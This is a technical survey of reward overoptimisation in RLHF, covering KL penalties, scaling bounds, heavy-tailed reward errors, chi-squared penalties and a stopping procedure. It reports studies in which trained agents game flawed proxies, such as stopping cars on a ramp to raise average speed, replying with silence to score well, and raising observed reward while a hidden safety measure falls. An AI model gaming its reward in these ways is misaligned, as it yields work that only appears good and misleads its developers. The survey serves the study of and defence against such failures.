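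Among models of the same size, the usual training statistics (training loss and accuracy on preference pairs) were poor predictors of the win rate.

This seems to happen because a fixed set of comparisons leaves most of the policy's behaviour unconstrained. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely at first, and labellers chose A over B once and B over A once. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy is equally likely to write A and B. This includes a policy that writes each of them half the time, but also one that writes both equally rarely and almost always writes C, which no labeller has seen.

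Online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs for a judge to compare, covers more of those responses. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used it to train story-writing policies with AI judges. Their gold reward came from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. In one set of runs, they tested DPO coefficients from 0.1 (the tightest constraint) to 0.002 (the loosest). The loosest setting peaked at 1,122 Elo points under the gold judge, compared with less than 400 for the tightest. The gold judge's ratings generally rose as the constraint loosened, so a tight limit would have prevented most of the improvement over the 260 steps of these runs. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to the new pairs alone, but they do show that whether a coefficient is safe or wasteful depends on the setup.

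### How much improvement the comparisons can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the KL budget should depend on the number of comparisons. It concludes that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of the KL budget $K$ and the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$.

They derive this from a simplified model. Imagine a large pool of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them relevant. Someone compares $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the policy uses the results to pick a relevant response. The reference policy picks without regard to reward. The policy's average gain over it is then at most

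$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof establishes the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the reference policy. Let $f$ be the gain multiplied by some positive number $t$. Because the rewards are normally distributed, the second term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

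$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit comes from the number of responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The highest of $N$ normal draws exceeds their mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average, and setting $N = 2pM$ gives the limit. When both budgets are large, a developer can get within a factor of about √2 of the overall bound by comparing every pair in a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and choosing the winner.

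Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 22%. The gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the logarithm rises only from 9.2 to 13.8. The KL budget worth using rises from about 9 nats to about 14. Doubling the gain attainable with 10,000 comparisons would take 10^16 comparisons. These figures assume that every response is relevant to every prompt. If only 1% are, the hundredfold increase in data raises the gain by 37%.

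To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured each proxy's peak gold reward on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The results were similar for the larger proxies and when noise changed a third of the labels.

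The returns on comparisons diminish very quickly, but the exact figure of 22% is less certain. A curve based on plain $\log M$ fit almost as well as the square root (99.0%), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The fitted curves also included a free constant, so they support the shape of the law but don't confirm the percentage. The gold rewards for individual prompts weren't quite normally distributed, though the law still seems to hold. The experiment only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, without training one.

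The bound also levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves eventually fall. The proof uses an ideal reward model, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data. A policy that optimised such a model harder would stop improving but wouldn't get worse on average. Real reward models are often too confident about unfamiliar responses, which is why gold reward peaks and then falls as policies optimise them harder.

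The law applies only when all the pairs are chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover comparisons collected on the policy's latest responses. It is probably better to spend money on those comparisons, or on a larger reward model, than on more pairs chosen in advance. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 Elo points with a reward model of its own size and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter reward model.

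### Whether stronger policies overoptimise more

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that, contrary to their expectation, the larger one did not exploit the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. For both policies, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. But two sizes are too few to show a trend, and both models are weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their scaling laws may break down once policies are capable enough to manipulate the reward model.

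In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that size had a much stronger effect. They trained agents on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, using nine flawed proxy rewards, and varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine proxies, larger agents got a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

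In one traffic task, the true goal was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents let cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Above a certain size, the agents stopped the merging cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but meant that the people in those cars never finished their commutes. Neither the smaller agents' results nor the correlation between proxy and true reward gave any warning of this. The correlation was positive in nearly every task, including most of those where larger agents did worse.

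These were small networks trained from scratch, and the researchers deliberately built a flaw into each proxy, so the five-out-of-nine result is weak evidence about language models. The sudden drops are still a reason not to assume that a larger model's training run will be safe because a smaller model's was.

More recent evidence suggests that the effect depends on the judge. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes with the same 4-billion-parameter judge. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the run, around step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. When the judge gave only its verdict, larger policies kept reaching higher gold ratings, without an early peak. These results are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so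 they don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues. A larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

The reasoning judge was more accurate on a fixed test set, but the verdict-only judge produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. Reasoning itself may not be at fault, because the two kinds of judge were trained with different methods. The gold judge also gave verdicts without reasoning and may have shared the preferences of similar judges. When another model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from verdict-only training 42 times, or about half the time. In one setting, 94% of the verdict-only policy's highest-rated stories began with the same line, and a gold reward that doesn't penalise such repetition is a poor substitute for readers.

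Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite effect of size. Their 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, and their 6.9-billion-parameter model did so much less. Under DPO, however, a larger policy also means a larger implicit reward model, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) sorts earlier findings by whether size makes a problem worse, better or neither, and lists findings on overoptimisation under all three.

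These results are compatible if a stronger policy does worse only when the reward model has a flaw that the weaker policy couldn't exploit. Developers can't know in advance whether the reward model has such a flaw, so reusing the last model's number of training steps seems unwise. It seems sensible to enlarge the reward model along with the policy and to look for a peak earlier in the run.

### A theorem about catastrophe

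All these experiments measured a decline in average quality, such as worse summaries or duller stories. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when optimising a flawed reward leads to disaster. It considers an agent that knows its environment perfectly and picks whatever policy maximises a proxy reward. The proxy is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

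They define catastrophe using two reference points. The first is the value obtained by a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of human preferences, such as an untrained network that does nothing useful or harmful. The second, usually far worse, is the value obtained by a superb optimiser of an arbitrary reward. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $v$ between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

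$$\frac{1}{a}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(u)\big)$$

Bern($v$) is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$, and $u$ is the value of optimising an arbitrary reward plus half its standard deviation. The number $a$ is the highest chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

The proof is easiest to follow in a simple case. Suppose each outcome is safe or unsafe at random, and very few are safe. The outcomes are divided into $L$ groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. For this choice to be reliably safe, the outcome with the highest proxy reward has to be safe in most of the groups. Safety in one group is independent of safety in another, so the designer has to supply the information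 needed to identify a safe outcome $L$ times, where $L$ is $1/a$.

With $v$ = 0.5 and $u$ = 0.001, the coin term is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits of information. A comparison of two responses supplies at most one bit, so supplying that much information would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers in practice. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would need a list of millions or billions of safe outcomes.

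The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but several of them don't describe RLHF well.

- **No generalisation.** The rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is bad reveals nothing about its neighbours. Real reward models generalise all the time. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward, and argue that the requirement stays just as large. That argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a given group, $1/a$ would fall to about 1 and the requirement to a few bits.
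- **Unrelated preferences.** What people want is independent of which outcomes are attainable. But people evolved to want things that Earth provides, such as oxygen.
- **A fixed proxy.** The designer specifies the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment. Collecting fresh comparisons during training breaks this assumption, and the researchers name it as a promising way out.
- **A perfect optimiser.** RLHF usually stops well short of the best policy for its reward model. A deployed model with frozen weights also isn't explicitly maximising anything, though it might behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave that case open.
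- **Rewards for outcomes only.** A reward model for chat scores the response itself, which is closer to judging an action. The assumption fits better when an agent works on a long task and training rewards only the final result.

All the information in the proxy also counts towards the requirement, including what it learned about human preferences from pretraining text, so the comparisons don't have to supply all of it. An ordinary RLHF run on chat responses therefore doesn't obviously lead to catastrophe. The combination to avoid is a fixed, outcome-based reward for long tasks with as much optimisation as the developer's resources allow.

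More encouragingly, the same paper proves that for any amount of information above zero, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than the uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. The proof limits optimisation with a KL penalty. This matches the first half of Gao and colleagues' curves, but it proves only that a good combination of proxy and limit exists. A developer can't use it to determine whether a particular reward model is part of such a combination, or when to stop optimising.

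Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) have since revised the reference points in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The upper one is now the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and the lower one is the value of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than no robot, while a catastrophe undoes much of what people have built.

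### A procedure for stopping

The experiments used a gold reward to find the peak, and a developer needs a substitute for it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the trained system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. A developer who runs these checks throughout training can use the results to decide when to stop.

1. **Set aside prompts and judges before training.** The judges should include people and at least one AI model from a different family than the reward model. Their verdicts must never enter the training data, or they stop being an independent check.
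2. **Save checkpoints at evenly spaced values of $d$**, for example at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in Gao and colleagues' runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so evenly spaced steps have about the same effect. If the policy is larger than the last one, add more checkpoints early in the run.
3. **Compare each checkpoint with the best one so far**, in random order and without telling the judges which is which. About 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that the new checkpoint wins only 45% of the time, at the 5% significance level. At $1 to $10 per human comparison, that costs $780 to $7,800 per checkpoint.
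4. **Check the reward model's predictions against the verdicts.** When it scores a new response 1 point higher, judges should prefer that response 73% of the time. If they prefer it 55% of the time, most of the predicted improvement isn't real, even if the policy is still getting better.
5. **Read the responses for signs of a peak.** Look for growing length, repeated openings and stock phrases. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. Treat a sudden jump in the proxy reward as a warning too, since it accompanied the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found. Distance from a trusted policy is a weaker signal. Each of the three distance-based detectors they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.
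6. **Repeat a bad result on new prompts before acting on it.** With ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.
7. **If the decline is real, go back to the best checkpoint.** When two checkpoints are about equally good, keep the earlier one. Then either stop, or collect fresh comparisons of that checkpoint's responses, retrain the reward model and start another round.

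This works only for tasks on which the held-out judges can tell better responses from worse ones. Where they can't, the developer can use problems with known answers instead, provided that those problems resemble the real work. Without such problems, the developer can't locate the peak and should stop at a smaller KL divergence than that of the last run whose results someone could check.

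## What a KL penalty does and does not guarantee

The KL penalty provides guarantees, but they are narrow. A developer might hope to rely on it where nobody can judge a model's work, because it needs no evaluators and keeps the policy near a model that the developer already knows.

### What stays rare

If the reference policy gives some behaviour zero probability, so does every policy at a finite KL divergence from it. For behaviour that is only rare, the protection depends on the size of the divergence. If the reference policy does something with probability $q$ and the policy does it with probability $p$, the KL divergence between them is at least

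$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If a behaviour appears in one of every billion responses from the reference policy, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the reference can show it in at most 0.08% of responses. At 1 nat the limit is 6%, and at 10 nats, where Ziegler and colleagues held their cheerful-writing policy, it is 52%. These are worst cases, in which all the divergence comes from making that one behaviour more common. But a rare behaviour is sure to stay rare only if the divergence is small compared with log(1/q), where q is the behaviour's frequency under the reference policy. In this example, log(1/q) is about 21.

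The penalty protects more if the reward has a limited range. In the closed-form solution, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(range/β). With scores that span 5 points and β at 0.5, that factor is about 22,000, so a behaviour that starts at one in a billion stays below 1 in 45,000. With β at 0.1, the factor is $e^{50}$, which rules out almost nothing.

Other measures of distance can be much worse than KL. One alternative is to limit the total probability that the policy may move. A 1% limit would let it move 1% of its probability onto an act that the reference policy never performs. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the proxy reward become more likely.

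A KL penalty does little to limit behaviour that the reference policy already shows often. For example, going from flattering users 30% of the time to 90% raises the KL divergence by only 0.8 nats.

### The penalty as a Bayesian update

The closed-form solution has the same structure as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference policy as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the fit to the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the result for an agent's whole sequence of actions.

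On this reading, β sets how much the reward counts as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update, and a very weak one as amounting to treating the reward as absolute truth.

The Bayesian reading also explains why a KL penalty is useful even with a perfect reward. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so a model given the same request for a story would write the same one every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. The penalty helps preserve a spread of answers, which developers can use to estimate the model's uncertainty.

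It also separates two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong, because of the reward or the reference policy, or training may fall short of a good target. Sometimes a developer can reach the target without training. If the only requirement is that the model never swears, the developer can discard each response that contains a swear word and sample again, which gives exactly the reference policy's distribution over responses without swear words.

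But Bayes' rule doesn't test whether evidence is sound, so training a policy on a faulty reward correctly updates it on false evidence. Korbak and colleagues accept that a policy can exploit errors in its reward model. They add that their account gives little help in choosing β and doesn't yet explain why reward in RLHF runs grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula does produce that pattern, at least for normally distributed rewards. The optimal policy then gains $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ at a divergence of $K$ nats, the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived.

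### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The harm false evidence can do depends on how often extreme errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and asks whether optimizing the proxy under a KL penalty can still increase the true reward. The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning the chance that the error exceeds a large value $t$. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, this chance falls at least exponentially fast as $t$ grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of returns on financial assets, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

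They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any average reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches that reward at that divergence. It does so by very occasionally writing a response with an enormous score. The table applies the formula for $p$ and $q$ above to three such policies.

| Probability the policy puts on extreme rewards | Gain in average proxy reward | Cost if the chance of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^2$ | Cost if it is $e^{-t}$ |
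|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on rewards of 1,000 or more | At least 1 | 0.006 nats | About 1 nat |
| 0.000001 on rewards of 1,000,000 or more | At least 1 | 0.00001 nats | About 1 nat |
| 0.0001 on rewards of 1,000,000 or more | At least 100 | 0.002 nats | About 100 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for a given gain in average reward shrinks towards zero as the rewards become more extreme. With the exponential tail, each extra point of average reward still requires about 1 nat. With a normal distribution, the policy in the first row would have a KL divergence of about 500 nats.

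A policy this close to the reference policy also has almost the same average true reward, provided that the true reward is light-tailed, so training sharply raises its score but barely changes its true quality. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name is somewhat too strong, because the theorem predicts wasted training rather than disaster.

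Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward are much less harmful. The factor exp((true reward + error)/β) then splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so the policy favours good responses exactly as strongly as it would with no error. The errors add to the KL divergence but never reduce the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises it without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of exp(error/β) is infinite, so no optimal policy exists.

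Independence is a strong assumption, and it probably fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. The true reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Responses whose true reward is within 1 of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have no error. A proxy reward above 6 then comes from a mediocre response with a large positive error more than a million times as often as from an excellent response. If a policy selects for higher and higher proxy rewards, its true reward falls back to the average.

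Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open reward models Kwa and colleagues tested.

Those tests used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat with the larger one. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

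Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so they also searched for the token sequences that the larger reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03.

The results are consistent with light tails but far from conclusive. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so a better search might find a much higher score. The experiments measured the tails of the reward, not of its errors, and both models are small by current standards.

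A developer who doesn't want to depend on the tails can bound the reward, for instance by clipping every score to a fixed range. The limit has to apply to each response. If the developer instead caps the benefit from the average reward, a policy near the cap gains most by reducing its KL divergence, which returns the true reward to its starting level. Clipping is a problem when real outcomes are extreme, since a trading agent with clipped rewards can get the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

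Pass/fail checks and rubric scores are bounded, so the heavy-tail problem shouldn't arise with them. A wrong pass can still do harm, because it raises a response's probability by the same factor as a correct pass.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

Staying close to the reference policy is only as safe as that policy, which is usually a language model trained to imitate people. Even if those people would never do something, a limited number of examples can't rule it out, so the model must assign it some probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that a strong optimiser can use this probability.

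Keeping a policy close to a model that imitates people well doesn't necessarily keep it close to the people. If the people never perform some act and the model gives it a 1% chance, the KL divergence from the people to the model, which is the usual measure of imitation, is only 0.01 nats. But a policy allowed to diverge from the model by 1 nat can perform the act 36% of the time, and its divergence from the people is infinite.

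The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives shorter programs more prior weight. It states that after an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. The limit on the divergence depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward, the event and a few other details, but not on how careful the people were or how long the policy keeps acting.

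The proof pairs each hypothesis with a variant that makes the same predictions until the new event, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If the variant takes 30 more bits to describe, it starts with about a billionth of the original's weight. Past data can't lower that ratio, because both hypotheses made the same predictions about it. The imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least one in a billion to reward-maximising behaviour from the event onward, so a policy that switches to that behaviour has a KL divergence of at most 21 nats from the imitator.

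Thirty bits is only an illustration. The description has to include a search procedure and Bayes' rule. Cohen and colleagues call this part small, but even a simple version would probably take thousands of bits of code without I/O, which makes the limit thousands of nats. This is not a concern for a single chat response held to 10 nats. It matters more for an agent that keeps acting, because the theorem counts divergence over the agent's whole lifetime, and a small allowance for each action adds up.

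More training data helps surprisingly little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come eventually grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of time. Developers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, since they keep encountering new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

The experiment used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight base model, as both the reference policy and the environment. The trained policy played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and a sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues first tried a per-token KL penalty, but it was either too weak to restrain a high-scoring strategy or too strong for the policy to learn anything. They then built a policy that strictly limited the total KL to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

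The teacher policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and many empty exchanges fit into a 256-token conversation. The policy used most of its KL budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the original model's conversations over the policy's in 85% of comparisons when the budget was 10 nats and 89% when it was 20.

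A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the policy had probably moved further from the human data than from the model trained on that data. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, although the divergence per token was lower. They advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

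The experiment supports part of the argument, that a policy can steer an imitative model into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, with only a small KL penalty. But silence was simple for reasons specific to silence, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising strategies are usually simple. The reward was also very easy to exploit, and fine-tuning the reference policy on good teaching would probably increase the KL penalty for silence.

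Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the trusted people act, and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. If three hypotheses give a risky act probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0%, and the only alternative 90%, 98% and 100%, the imitator never takes the risky act and takes the alternative 90% of the time. It asks a person for help in the remaining 10% of cases.

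If the true hypothesis is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an act more probability than the people do. A policy within some KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the people, so it will never do anything they would never do. The imitator also asks for help less often over time. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. An ensemble might approximate one, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could miss a relevant hypothesis. Staying this close to human behaviour could also limit how far a model can surpass people.

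### Correlated proxies and chi-squared divergence

A different approach keeps the ordinary reference policy and changes the measure of distance. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that developers choose a proxy reward because it tracks the true reward in the situations they have in mind. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as when optimising such a proxy results in a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. The two rewards may differ by any amount in states that the reference policy doesn't visit.

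They replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence (χ²). Where the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If every response the policy writes is 22,000 times as likely as before, the KL divergence is 10 and χ² is about 22,000. Measuring rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

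$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof splits the proxy reward into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

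With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375. If the same proxy gain comes with a χ² of 9, the bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. A developer can estimate the proxy gain and χ² during training, but not the correlation, which depends on the true reward.

A χ² penalty also closes most of the loophole created by heavy tails. Raising the probability of an event from one in a million to one in a thousand produces a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats, but a χ² divergence of about 1.

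The other change is to compare how often two policies visit each state, as well as which actions they choose there. In a simulated insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step chooses nearly the same actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in a broad family of penalties that compare only actions, including KL and χ², none can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

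They tested this on three tasks from Pan and colleagues' study of flawed rewards, plus a small grid world and an RLHF task. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL over actions | χ² over states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
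|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

All of these penalties worked far better than no penalty. For insulin, comparing states accounted for nearly all the difference, since a KL penalty over states and actions reached −48.9. In the tomato world, the switch to χ² mattered more. The advantage for RLHF is weak evidence because it is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer can't do.

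To estimate how often each policy visits each state, the method trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states apart. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that the original method trained the discriminator too little, so policies still strayed into states that the reference policy never visited. Training it longer greatly reduced this in some tasks.

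Liu and colleagues also changed the objective. Their policy maximises its true reward in the worst case over every possible reward with the given correlation to the proxy. In the same units as before, that worst case is

$$r \cdot \text{proxy gain} \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\text{proxy gain})^2}$$

In the earlier example, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.41. The formula penalises only the part of the movement that did not contribute to the proxy gain.

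The new policies had the best worst-case rewards and stayed competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is partly due to the setup, since the test used the same kind of worst case as the training. The developer still has to supply a fixed proxy, a reference policy and a value for the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several correlation values and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

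### Agents on long tasks

In ordinary chat training, the policy writes one response and receives one score, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two KL divergences also agree when each token counts as an action, provided that each action has a predictable result and only one sequence of actions can lead to each state. Text generation meets both conditions because writing a token adds it to the end of the existing text.

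An agent that uses tools usually meets neither condition. Its actions can have unpredictable results, since a web search may return different pages tomorrow, and many sequences of commands can leave a computer with the same files deleted. Kwa and colleagues' theorem for language models also assumes predictable results, but their basic point about heavy-tailed rewards doesn't depend on that assumption.

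Small changes also accumulate. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of leaving a safe state at each step, and training raises this to 2%. The divergence is only 0.004 nats per step, but the chance of still being in the safe state after 100 steps falls from 37% to 13%.

The total KL divergence over a whole task still limits how far the agent's effects on the world can change, even if tools behave unpredictably. But long tasks need large totals. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit over 10,000 tokens is 100 nats. Within that limit, the agent could make thousands of harmless changes in style, or it could become nearly certain to perform a single act that the reference policy would perform once in $10^{40}$ tasks, and the total doesn't show which has happened.

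A chi-squared penalty over states handles the accumulation better, but it relies on the reference policy having visited the states that matter. A stronger agent will probably reach states the reference policy never does, such as a half-finished software project that the older model could not have taken that far. The correlation gives no information about rewards in those states, and in Liu and colleagues' worst case those rewards can be arbitrarily bad.

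*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests that proxies often fail in such settings. It adapts safety grid worlds to text and trains models with up to 14 billion parameters on the reward they can observe. That reward reliably rose, but a hidden measure of safety did not improve and sometimes fell. Changing the prompts, the method for assigning credit to actions or the amount of exploration did not alter this pattern.

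A tighter limit keeps the agent close to behaviour for which there is good evidence. But *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that strong regularisation can also stop a model from learning beyond its reference policy. When training is meant to teach the agent tasks that the reference policy almost never completes, the penalty discourages the rare successes as strongly as it discourages rare harmful behaviour.

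## Keeping, changing or dropping the KL penalty

The KL penalty discourages rare successes, which is hard to justify when the reward is an automatic check that the policy can't easily exploit. In 2025, many teams training on verifiable rewards removed the penalty altogether.

### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the most explicit reason for dropping the KL penalty. RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the original model. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from the original, so the team considered the penalty unnecessary. Its model, built on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 50% on the competition mathematics test AIME 2024. DeepSeek's earlier run on the same base model scored 47% and took twice as many training steps.

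These scores don't show that removing the penalty helped. The team added its other techniques one at a time and reported how each changed the score as it rose from 30% to 50%, but removing the penalty was not one of those steps.

*GLM-4.5* (2025) omits the KL penalty without giving a reason. Its objective for agents that search the web or write code has no KL term either. In a separate stage that trained the model to follow instructions, the team saw no clear reward hacking in about 1,000 steps. But it credits the reward, which combined rules, a reward model and a critique model, so this is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

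Of the three reports, only *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the effect of removing the KL penalty. The team dropped it to allow larger changes to the policy, and found that this did not cause overoptimisation or destabilise training.

Some teams dropped the KL penalty because they didn't have enough memory. The penalty requires a second copy of the model, and for *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, the two copies did not fit on the team's two GPUs. A team that omits the penalty therefore may not have compared the alternatives.

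### Limiting drift from the sampling model

Lambert's *Lecture 10* reports that in 2026, as developers train models to use tools over many turns, they are again limiting drift, but from the model that generated the training samples. The penalty for drifting from a fixed reference policy is still disappearing. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy.

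The difference is easiest to see in one round of training:

1. A copy of the current policy, the sampling model, writes a batch of responses for the grader to score.
2. The training program updates the policy on this batch, often in several steps. The DAPO team used 16.
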